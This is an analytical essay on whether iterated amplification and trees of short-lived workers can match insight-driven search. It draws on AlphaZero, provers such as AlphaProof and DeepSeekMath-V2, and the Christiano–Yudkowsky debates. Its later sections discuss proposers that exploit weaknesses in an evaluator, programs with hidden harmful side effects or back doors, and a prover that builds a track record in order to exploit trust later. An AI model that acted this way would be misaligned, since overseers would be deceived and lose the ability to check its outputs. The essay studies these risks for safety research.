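*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report by Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes in general terms how AI systems split a problem into smaller claims while some agents supervise others and abandon dead ends. Pagel also notes that Alpöge made repeated attempts with Claude. Neither Pagel's account nor the passages Zvi quotes from Alpöge's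 statement give the number of agents or the size of their contexts for the Riemann proof.

The length of the Lean archive answers part of the question. At ten tokens per line, its 17.4 million lines would come to about 174 million tokens. A context of a million tokens would hold less than 1% of the finished proof, so different parts must have been written and checked with most of the rest out of view. Lean makes this possible because a later proof can use a lemma's statement without its proof.

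But the archive contains the finished argument and doesn't show the order in which the ideas came. Claude may have found the main argument first and split up the formal work afterwards, or it may have discovered important parts while trying to prove individual lemmas. A Lean proof also needn't follow the written argument it accompanies. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found such a mismatch in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

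The Riemann proof was probably found partly by dividing the work. A mathematician chose the starting point, Claude supplied major ideas over a long collaboration, and the formal work was too large to do in one context. The zeta run also divided the testing of ideas. But in both cases, whoever directed the work could learn from earlier attempts, and in the lemma-splitting provers, the call that writes the main sketch is given the whole theorem. None of these experiments replaced that call with a tree of short-lived workers, so they did not test factored cognition on problems where finding the plan takes more than one session.

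## Can repeated rounds of training make the search affordable?

Supporters of iterated amplification reply that nobody has to run the enormous trees in the midpoint model, because each round of amplification and distillation only has to search a little deeper than the last.

If every question splits into two subquestions and the tree goes down 30 levels, running the whole tree to answer one question takes about 2.1 billion sessions. In iterated amplification, each training example takes one session of coordination and two calls to the current model, regardless of how many rounds came before. With 10,000 examples in each of 30 rounds, training takes 900,000 sessions and calls, and the finished model answers a new question in one call.

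This works only if the model can learn a general rule from those examples. Christiano and colleagues compare methods of this kind to dynamic programming, in which a program stores the answers to subproblems in a table and reuses them, except that a neural network replaces the table. In the midpoint search with 200-bit states, the table could have 2²⁰⁰ entries, too many to store. A network could replace it only if the entries follow a pattern that the network can learn from a tiny sample of them.

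### How AlphaZero learns from a partial search

The best-known success of this approach is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi in 2017. Chess alone has something like 10¹²⁰ possible games, so the program could never search the full tree. It has a network that looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win. The program plays against itself and improves the network as follows:

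1. It explores a small part of the tree, mostly along moves that the network suggests.
2. Where it stops exploring, it uses the network's estimate of who will win.
3. It picks a move using everything the search found. This is usually a better choice than the network's first suggestion.
4. Training adjusts the network to suggest the moves that the search preferred, and to predict who actually won the game.

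The next search is then stronger for the same amount of work, because the network's estimates of the positions where the search stops already reflect earlier searches. If each search looked ten moves ahead and the network learned its results perfectly, the second search would in effect look twenty moves ahead, and the third would look thirty.

AlphaZero also has the rules of the game, which determine who won. Christiano and colleagues say the key difference is that iterated amplification has no such external objective. Formal mathematics is closer to chess in this respect, because Lean can check whether a proof is valid.

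### The 2018 exchange

In early 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to AI safety was doomed. In a comment on the announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, a reader asked about creative insight, in which a new solution appears "seemingly out of nowhere" after hours or years of thought. The reader guessed that people build and test conceptual frameworks for the problem and use them to guide a search. But people can't inspect the heuristics their brains have learned, so it was unclear how they could break such a task into subquestions.

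Christiano replied that if reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) can produce creative behaviour, then so can amplification that starts from a small core of abilities. The amplification step can carry out the search itself. The reader objected that this would make amplification exponentially slow. Christiano answered that AlphaZero's search tree is also exponentially large, so it explores a small part of the tree, trains a model to imitate the result, and uses that model at the leaves of the next search. He thought the difficult problem was how to search this way without introducing optimisation for harmful ends.

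Another participant, also thinking about safety, suggested that a brute-force search would probably find a harmful answer that an imperfect evaluator would accept. The reader worried that the search would take too much computation for anyone to reach such an answer.

Christiano also pointed to a comment by someone he called Will, probably William Saunders, who won part of the prize for another post. Will described a search for a string of bits that passes some test:

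1. Start with an agent A₀ and amplify it, so that it tries every string of length d₀, at a cost of 2^d₀.
2. Distil the results into a new agent, A₁, which solves problems of this size faster because it has learned which parts of the tree to prune.
3. Amplify A₁ to search to a greater depth, d₁, for less than 2^d₁.
4. Distil again to get A₂, and continue.

Suppose d₀ is 10, and A₁ learns to judge in one call whether a partial string with ten bits missing can be completed. A search through 20-bit strings then takes 1,024 calls, one for each way of filling in the first ten bits, instead of about a million trials. If A₂ learns to do the same with twenty bits missing, a search through 30-bit strings also takes 1,024 calls. With 1,000 training problems per round, three rounds take about three million trials and calls in total, while trying every string takes about a billion trials for a single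 30-bit problem.

### A rule about the first bit

The reader wasn't convinced that what the agent learned on short strings would help with longer ones. Suppose the problem supplies some data t, and the agent has learned that the first bit of the answer is almost always the parity of t (whether t contains an odd or even number of 1s). For 10-bit answers, this rule nearly halves the search.

Now the agent has to find an 11-bit answer. It asks one copy of itself to find an answer that starts with 0 and another to find one that starts with 1. Neither copy can use the parity rule, because the question has already fixed the first bit. Each has to try 1,024 strings, for a total of 2,048, the same as blind search. The agent at the top could have used the rule to choose between the branches, but the rule is somewhere in the network's parameters and the agent can't look it up.

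The suggested repair was to also train the agent to estimate how likely the search on a given partial answer is to succeed. The agent at the top asks for this estimate for both branches and searches the more promising one first. A complete search of one branch takes 1,024 trials. If the parity rule is right 95% of the time, the second branch is needed only one time in twenty, so the average is at most about 1,075 trials, though the worst case is still 2,048.

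This is a good answer to the original challenge. The agent only has to give an estimate, which training can improve by comparing it with what the search found. It doesn't have to know that it is using parity, just as a chess player can see that a position is strong without explaining why. Workers who write out a proof one bit at a time need the same kind of estimate, and here they get it from earlier, smaller searches.

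The repair also shows that training depends heavily on which questions the designers include. Christiano and colleagues say that the training questions have to cover the questions people care about and every subquestion that comes up in answering them. In the reader's example, the agent had practised on complete problems but not on judging partial answers.

The reader then asked about other forms of heuristic. For example, the agent might have learned to run an algorithm G on t that produces a list of guesses to check in order. An agent could rate a partial answer by seeing whether any of G's guesses begins with it, but only if it can also run G on the larger problem.

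One reply was that not every heuristic has to carry over, as long as enough do to keep extending the search. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, began with a network that predicted experts' moves. The network didn't learn everything the experts knew, but it learned enough to guide the search. The other reply was that an agent that can run G on small problems may also be able to run it on large ones. Simple reinforcement learning methods were bad at this in 2018, and the commenter thought that weakness might leave a range of problems that only an unaligned agent could solve, at least for a while.

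### When small problems teach the wrong lesson

Ramanujan's street is a case where small problems are enough. Blind search through streets of up to 50 houses finds the house numbers 1, 6 and 35. A learner that picks up the rule from these can predict the rest without searching longer streets.

Cryptographic hash functions are at the other extreme. They scramble their input so thoroughly that changing one bit changes about half of the output. Suppose an agent has to find an input that gives a particular output. However many small cases it has solved, it still gives a 50% chance to each branch of the next search, answers that start with 0 and answers that start with 1. The commenter who defended the repair considered this case out of scope because people can't solve it either. They asked for an example that people can solve but whose heuristics don't carry over to larger sizes.

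Proofs can supply something close to this. In the earlier example of a property that passes from each number to the next, lemmas cut the work of reaching 1,024 from 1,024 steps to 21. But they save only one step in reaching 8 (seven instead of eight), and they add a step in reaching 4 (five instead of four). An agent trained on targets up to 4 would learn to avoid lemmas, even though they save most of the steps for large targets.

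Increasing the size gradually would help, because the lemmas already save one step at size 8. But the search has to try lemmas before training can reward them, and an agent that has learned to prune them won't try them. Bad guidance can also make a search slower than no guidance would. Theorists have constructed trees on which AlphaZero's type of search takes far longer than trying every branch, because each step towards the best outcome looks slightly worse than stopping.

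How much repeated training can reduce the search also depends on whether easier problems lead up to a hard idea. Suppose an idea has 40 bits of surprise, but four sets of problems lead up to it, and each problem needs an idea about ten bits beyond what the model could guess after training on the previous set. Each problem then takes about 710 guesses for an even chance of solving it. With 1,000 problems in each set, the total is under three million guesses. If no easier problems lead up to the idea, the model needs about 760 billion guesses for an even chance of finding it.

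Ought's workers also lacked this gradual build-up when they opened a textbook halfway through. A model trained on the earlier exercises can supply it, just as a chess network can supply a master's patterns. The claim that short-lived workers can't develop intuition may still be true, but they can use the model's instead.

Christiano wrote that he was fine with amplification failing at a task if a reinforcement learning agent can't solve it either. For each powerful AI technique, he wanted to find a safe counterpart that works nearly as well, starting with reinforcement learning and AlphaZero. The reader pointed out that Christiano must mean particular agent designs, since a sufficiently general agent could learn to do anything.

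That is a reasonable standard for a company choosing between two ways to train a model. It is less reassuring in the case of Ramanujan, because amplification can match reinforcement learning only if the amplified system searches equally well. A conventional agent can learn from long attempts in which it remembers its earlier mistakes. If amplification has to use short sessions with no memory of earlier mistakes, it may learn from worse examples, as the comparisons between single agents and subagents suggest.

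### Five tasks with known decompositions

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that a person can identify smaller components of a given piece of a task, and can do very small instances of the task unaided. For example, a person could divide defending a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact.

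In their experiments that autumn, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei avoided the first assumption by replacing the person with a fixed program. They wrote a rule for dividing each of five tasks, and trained a second network to imitate it so that they rarely had to run the program.

| Task | Question | How the program divides it | Times consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after 32 identical shuffles? | Ask where it is after 16, then where that position leads after 16 more | 7,000 |
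| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from two others? | Ask for the values of those two, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all 6-bit strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | Ask for the first point on the way, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
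| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points containing this one? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |

The problems started at size 8 and grew whenever the model's accuracy reached 85%, up to size 64. A model trained directly on correct answers needed tens of millions of them, while the amplified model needed only thousands of examples of how to divide a question. The amplified model learned almost as fast, though each question took about twice as much computation. OpenAI notes that piecing the small steps together by hand would have taken exponentially more work. So the experiments showed, on small problems, that training can replace a tree too large to run.

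The shortest-path task even includes some discovery. To find the first step of a route, the program compares the model's current suggestion with another candidate, sometimes a random neighbouring point, and keeps the more promising one. The suggestions start out useless and improve through trial and error, without anyone supplying a route. This is a small version of learning which subquestion to ask next. Christiano and colleagues expect that a sophisticated enough model could also take over identifying useful subquestions.

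But people had chosen what to ask about, the first step, and had written the rule for comparing candidates. Each point also had only two outgoing links on average, so a random guess was often right. The experiments therefore didn't test whether a system can discover a good way to divide a problem.

Christiano and colleagues argue that learning to divide realistic tasks should still be easier than learning to solve them, since dividing a task with the model's help is strictly easier than solving it without help. This is true in the sense that anyone who can solve a task alone can ignore the model and answer, but that person may not be able to write useful subquestions. Ramanujan, for example, solved the street puzzle at once but couldn't say much about how.

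Another difficulty is that errors compound from round to round. If an answer needs three subanswers and each is independently right 99% of the time, the combined answer is right about 97% of the time. If each round learns from the previous round's answers without correcting them, accuracy falls to about 9% after five rounds. In the experiments, the model's accuracy at each depth was slightly below that of the amplified system it was imitating. Training worked because the model became almost perfect on the easy questions before the harder ones depended on them.

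### Provers that train on their own searches

In theorem proving, a checker can remove wrong answers before they become training data. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof by applying AlphaZero's method to Lean, and published the details in November 2025. AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal statements, many of them machine translations of the same problems, and learned from the proofs and disproofs it found. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, after people had translated them into Lean.

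AlphaProof trained further while attempting the hardest problems. Over two or three days, it generated a very large number of variants of the problem, some easier, and learned from the ones it could solve. This is a practical way to build the intermediate steps to an idea that is too surprising to guess directly. But the network learned from complete searches, in which the program kept track of the whole tree, so it did far more than answer short questions.

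DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in April 2025, is closer to iterated amplification. Its developers used a large general-purpose model to split hard theorems into lemmas, and a prover with 7 billion parameters to prove each lemma. When the small prover had proved all of a theorem's lemmas but couldn't prove the theorem in one piece, they joined the lemma proofs into a complete proof. They used a few hundred of these complete proofs as the first training examples for a model that would write whole proofs.

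That is one round of amplification followed by distillation, and Lean guaranteed that the training examples were correct. But most of the later training was ordinary reinforcement learning against Lean, and the model that wrote the lemmas was given the whole theorem and had already learned a lot of mathematics.

AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 are good evidence that training can turn slow searches for proofs into much faster ones. Both use the proof checker Lean to select the results they learn from. Christiano and his colleagues intended iterated amplification for questions whose answers no program can check, so a wrong answer in one round can become training data for the next.

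## Can intuition propose while a divided process judges?

A person or a trained network could propose ideas by intuition, and a tree of short-lived workers might then only need to judge them. Similarly, AlphaZero's network suggests moves and a search tests them. Lean can judge formal proofs, but the tree would have to tell good proposals from bad ones itself on questions that no program can check.

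### Search in place of insight

This compromise came up in 2018, in a discussion of whether amplification can work at all. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines copies of a smart agent who starts out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stops running when the day ends. He asks how a system of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation. This method trains neural networks using second derivatives without writing out the full table of them, which would have 10¹² entries for a network with a million parameters. Yudkowsky chose it because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use it in a design.

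He expected such agents to succeed only by mechanically running a program that none of them understood. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but produces Chinese sentences by following rules. The agents' good intentions would be no protection, because none of them could tell what the whole system was doing.

In the comments, Christiano accepted that people sometimes solve problems with a stroke of creative insight. He suggested replacing that insight with a brute-force search, perhaps over the kinds of ideas a person would propose, and using an amplified process to evaluate each candidate. He agreed that this only reduces the problem of finding a good solution to that of securely evaluating one. Security matters because a powerful search may find a proposal that exploits a weakness in the evaluator. But the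 evaluator can be much larger than the search, which gives it a chance of detecting the exploit.

Evaluating a proposal might itself take insight, which would need another search and another evaluator. Christiano didn't expect this to repeat endlessly. He argued that to check a proposed theory for hidden harmful reasoning, the evaluator only has to carry out the kinds of search that go on inside the theory, which are easier than the search that found it. The process eventually reaches questions that a person can answer directly, provided that judging a proposal at every level takes only easier searches than finding it did.

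### Wide state

A critic in the same discussion doubted that short-lived workers could handle the problems that matter most. Some searches are easy to hand from one worker to the next. The simplex algorithm, which finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints, keeps everything it needs in one table of numbers, so each worker can do one step and pass the table on. Other searches have what the critic called "wide" state, which includes the current position, the places already tried, and earlier judgements about where to go.

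Two workers can explore two branches of a game tree separately if the branches are unrelated, but they need to communicate if a discovery in one branch changes how promising the other looks. The critic thought that creative work in science and engineering usually needs this kind of communication. A scientist who existed for only a week might spend all of it digesting what earlier scientists had done, and the next one might do the same.

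Christiano replied that many workers could each hold part of the state. If a theory describes a world that satisfies conditions A and B, one worker can be responsible for A and another for B. A worker who needs a result from another branch can ask for that whole branch to be recomputed. This is very wasteful, but Christiano never meant anyone to run the full tree.

He asked for an example of scientific understanding that couldn't be spread across many short-lived people. Yudkowsky had once suggested calculus. Christiano answered that people can distribute anything they can formalise, and that intuition is only a faster way to get to conclusions they could also reach by following the formal rules.

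That is convincing for using calculus, since a worker with a list of rules can differentiate x³ without knowing what a derivative is for. But "slowly" can mean an exponentially longer search. Christiano relies on training to close that gap, so his reply is only as strong as the case for repeated rounds of training.

Another participant thought success depended on the length of each session. A hundred thousand scientists working for a week each, one after another, might well match one scientist working for a year, because each could learn the earlier results in a day or two and still have time to add something. But this participant doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match a single scientist with a week, unless they acted as "human transistors" and ran a program they didn't understand.

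Christiano thought there was a good chance people could learn to break up tasks like inventing Hessian-free optimisation without acting as transistors. If they could, he expected good demonstrations within one or two years. When a reader asked about the demonstrations two years later, he said progress on easier questions was reasonable but much slower than he had hoped.

Splitting the roles avoids much of this dispute, because an undivided proposer can keep its wide state. The remaining question is how much of that state the judge needs. The judge needs none of it to check a finished formal proof, whose validity doesn't depend on what its author tried first, but may need a lot of it to assess a half-finished idea. If 650 approaches have already failed, a worker who hasn't heard of them could easily approve another that fails for the same reason.

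### What the judge can't see

In the original plan for iterated amplification, a person's way of thinking guides every step. Yudkowsky doubted that the plan would work, but thought this was its most interesting feature. A perfect imitation of a human has exactly that human's properties, including good intentions. A proposer trained only to score well with a judge has no such guarantee, because the tree supervises only its proposals, leaving the reasoning behind them unsupervised.

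Yudkowsky calls one form of this risk the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose a user asks an AI system for a program that solves Rubik's Cube. The user can easily test the program by running it on scrambled cubes and counting its moves. But the program might also operate the computer's memory in a pattern that sends out mobile-phone signals. These tests would never reveal that, because they only check that the program does X, while the user wants a program that does X and nothing else harmful.

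Selecting proposals by score favours those that the judge overrates, even if the proposer has no hidden purpose. Suppose the proposals' real quality and the judge's errors both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of the winning proposal's apparent lead over a typical one is then error. Choosing from more proposals still helps in this case, because the winner's real quality rises too. But if a few possible proposals fool the judge completely, a stronger search is more likely to find them, and the winner may have no real quality.

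This matters less in pure mathematics. If Lean accepts a proof and the formal statement means what its readers think it means, the theorem is true even if the prover was trying to mislead them. But a computer design or a company plan can pass every test and still do damage.

Christiano agreed that the X-and-only-X problem was real and didn't expect perfect imitation to solve it. He proposed giving a smarter overseer access to the weaker system's internal workings, so the overseer could tell when an action had been chosen for its harmful effects. He also wanted ways to find out when a system was most likely to behave badly. He described both as hard problems that remain even if amplification works.

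### Knowing what the proposer knows

*Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) sets a demanding standard for how much the overseer would have to know. It calls a question-answering system ascription universal if the system is better informed than any somewhat simpler computation, whatever beliefs one can reasonably ascribe to that computation.

People can ascribe beliefs to a computation in several ways. They can ask it questions, or they can watch a chess program's moves, assume it is trying to win, and work out what it must believe about the position. They can also look at what its output depends on. If a program outputs 1 for a number and would have output 0 if the number had been composite, it "knows" that the number is prime. The universal system has to do at least as well as the beliefs ascribed by any of these methods.

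"Better informed" can't mean more accurate every time, since a poorly informed guesser is sometimes lucky. Christiano defines it from the viewpoint of an onlooker with expectations E. Let E₁ be the evaluator's expectations and E₂ the proposer's. The evaluator dominates the proposer if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about E₁ and E₂,

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ].

If the evaluator dominates the proposer, an onlooker who knows what the evaluator expects won't change their mind on learning what the proposer expects. Suppose a tree of workers gives a formula a 50% chance of being true, while a prover that reasons like Ramanujan is almost certain of it. Most onlookers would move towards the prover's opinion. If so, the tree doesn't dominate the prover, because it hasn't taken account of whatever made the prover so confident.

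A universal evaluator would also protect against hidden tricks. In one of Christiano's examples, a computation proposes a computer design with a back door that an attacker could use. If the back door would work, a universal evaluator would detect it. But this protection only means that the onlooker has no reason to expect the trick to succeed, and the onlooker could be wrong.

Christiano wants the evaluator to need only slightly more computing power than the proposer. He hopes that, for some constant k, HCH with a budget of kN can dominate anything HCH could simulate with a budget of N. With k = 10, judging a prover that ran for 1,000 hours would take 10,000 hours. The commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* who thought reverse-engineering a prover could be slow doubted that the factor would be so small. If judging time grew as the square of the prover's running time, judging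 the same prover would take a million hours.

The commenter also gave a reason why it might take so much work. A prover like Ramanujan may pick promising statements using an approximate solution to the problem of logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved. The tree might first need a good theory of logical uncertainty to understand the prover, even though running the prover doesn't require one.

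*Towards formalizing universality* concedes much of this. Christiano imagines a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise by finding the table of numbers that maximises a certain formula, subject to constraints from known facts. The program forecasts well, but an argument that explains why may be much harder to find than the program, and a version of the argument people could understand may be much longer than the program. Some good methods may have no clean explanation.

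Christiano therefore lets the evaluator trust a method because it has worked, without finding such an argument. If a prover's hunches have been right in 95 of the 100 cases that mathematicians later settled, the tree can give the prover's next hunch about a 95% chance of being right. In the formula example, this brings the tree close to the prover's opinion without anyone understanding how the prover reached it.

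A track record is less informative about claims that nobody can check. The prover may be right in general, or only when someone can check. Both explanations predict the same 95 successes, so the evaluator has to rely on how likely each seemed beforehand. A critic worried that the second explanation could keep a probability of nearly 50%, which would be dangerous in a scheme that relies on such judgements repeatedly. Christiano questioned that figure and thought the second explanation would be catastrophic only if the prover was building trust in order to exploit it later. In that case, the evaluator would need to know about the prover's aims, which its answers don't reveal.

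The commenter also argued that if the overseer understands everything that training puts into a model, then training amounts to slowly programming the model by hand, one small nudge at a time, and could hardly compete with training that nobody has to understand. Christiano replied that the overseer needs to know only the facts the model has learned. Fitting a straight line to data is much easier than choosing the line by hand, but the fitted line probably captures no facts about the data that its user doesn't know.

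That answer works for a straight line because a person can see what the line implies. It is much less reassuring for a network with a chess master's skill, because people may be unable to put most of its knowledge into words.

Another commenter suggested a weaker rule of rejecting any computation that the tree can't understand within its budget. This would be safer but would probably exclude the most useful proposers. A mathematician could still accept a formal proof from a rejected prover, because Lean's check doesn't depend on how the prover found it. Universality is therefore most needed where the judge can't independently check the result.

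### Is judging easier than making?

Splitting the roles saves work only if judging a proposal is easier than producing it. Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, argues that people believe judging is generally easier because they are thinking of problems in NP. Solutions to those problems are easy to check by definition, so they are little evidence about other problems.

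Checking an answer can be harder than finding one. For example, it is trivial to write a program that halts, since a single instruction to stop is enough, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it will halt.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter objected that a judge only has to assess the program submitted, not every possible program. If someone submits a program that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops only when it finds one, the judge can refuse it and ask for another. The commenter compared this to asking for a tall pile of sand. A judge who can't tell whether a pile is just over six inches high can ask for a taller one.

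This is a good reply when the proposer is trying to help. A mathematician who can't follow an argument can ask for more detail, or for a proof in Lean, and a sensible proposer will choose something easy to check. The reply is weaker when the proposer is looking for cases the judge gets wrong, or when its training in effect searches for such cases. Another participant argued that this is the point of the halting example, because the judge has to be ready for any input, while the proposer can stick to cases it understands.

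Some properties of software are much easier to check than others. Suppose a company pays a contractor to write part of an app. The company can quickly find out whether the buttons work, because trying out the app is far easier than writing it. Finding out whether the code has security holes is much harder, and a contractor who wants to hide a flaw needs to hide only one. Formal verification could help in principle, but stating exactly what the code should do can take as much work as writing it.

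So some properties are easier to judge than others, and a proposal usually has to be judged on both kinds. The obfuscated arguments in debate were a hard case, since even expert debaters couldn't locate the flaws. In mathematics, people have spent more than a century making one important property, validity, checkable by machine, but they have done much less to make it possible to check whether an idea is worth pursuing.

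### Judges that learn

Researchers have begun to work out how much a verifier helps when nobody can write down its rules. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study a generator that proposes one step at a time and a verifier that learns to accept or reject each step. The verifier learns from an expert who points out the first bad step in an argument.

If an argument has 30 steps and a generator gets each one right a tenth of the time, it completes the whole argument about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If a perfect judge checks each step, the generator can retry just the rejected step, so it needs about ten tries per step, or 300 in total.

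Balcan and colleagues prove that the method still works with several generators as proposers, provided that at each step at least one has a reasonable chance of being right. One could be good at calculus, another at induction and a third at geometry. This is close to the compromise of letting intuition propose, and each intuition can be narrow.

The judge does more harm by accepting bad steps than by rejecting good ones. If it rejects half of the good steps, the example takes about 600 tries instead of 300. If it accepts 1% of the bad ones, about 8% of the accepted steps are bad, because the generator produces nine bad steps for every good one. The chance that all 30 accepted steps are good then falls to about 8%. Raising that chance to 97% requires a judge that accepts only about one in 10,000 bad steps.

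A verifier that must never accept a bad step can be very slow to learn. Suppose it has to learn which of 1,024 possible rules is correct. If it is allowed both to accept bad steps and to reject good ones, it can follow the majority of the rules that still fit the evidence. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of those rules, so it makes at most ten mistakes. If it may never accept a bad step, it has to reject every step that at least one remaining rule forbids, and in the worst case it wrongly rejects 1,023 good steps.

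The worst case arises when each rule forbids exactly one argument. The cautious verifier rejects each argument until the expert has approved it. A verifier that may make one wrongful acceptance can accept everything until the expert objects, and the objection identifies the rule. Allowing that one error therefore cuts total errors from 1,023 to one. But wrongful acceptances are the dangerous kind of error, and a safety-critical judge may not be able to tolerate even one.

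The verifier also has to be trained on arguments its own decisions lead to. If it wrongly rejects a good step, the generator may move on to unusual proposals that a perfect judge would never have faced. A verifier trained only on a perfect judge's decisions hasn't seen these proposals and may accept a bad one. Balcan and colleagues prove that this training can give much worse results than having an expert correct the verifier's own decisions.

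The main difficulty for a tree of short-lived workers is that the judge has to reject steps that are true but useless, as well as false ones. This is because the method assumes that the generator can continue from any accepted step to a complete solution. A checker like Lean rejects only the false steps. The judge also sees the problem and all the earlier steps, which may be too much to read in 15 minutes.

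*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) makes the stronger assumption explicit. Its verifier decides whether the beginning of a text can be completed in a way that meets the requirements. Access to such a verifier can make an intractable problem tractable, even in very simple settings. But the verifier answers the same kind of question as the workers who spell out a proof one bit at a time, and for proofs those questions are almost as hard as the original problem. The proposer then needs hardly any intuition of its own, since the verifier provides it.

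DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, shows that a learned judge can work in practice without Lean. The model writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. DeepSeek trained a grader on proofs that human experts had scored, then trained the prover to write proofs that the grader scored highly. DeepSeek also rewarded the prover for finding and fixing faults in its own work.

A grader trained only to give the right score can report faults that don't exist when it scores a proof low, so the developers added another layer of grading to check whether the faults were real. To help the grader keep up as the prover improved, they ran it many times on difficult proofs and trained it on the results. The system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

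This is good evidence that a judge doesn't have to be a formal checker. But olympiad proofs have agreed marking standards, and experts can settle most doubts about a score. The grader also read each proof as a whole, so the result doesn't show that short-lived workers could have done the grading in pieces.

Research proposals have no agreed grading standards. A grader could learn from researchers' opinions, but it would also learn their mistakes, and finding out which proposals were good might take years.

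A tree could use several judges and take the majority vote. If five judges each picked the better of two proposals 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. If each judge were right only 60% of the time, the majority would be right about 68% of the time. Copies of one model would probably gain less, since they tend to make the same mistakes. A tree might do better by splitting the question itself, for example into whether the proposed experiment could fail and what its failure would show. But someone has to know which subquestions separate a good proposal from one that only looks good, and researchers learn much of that by watching their own ideas fail.
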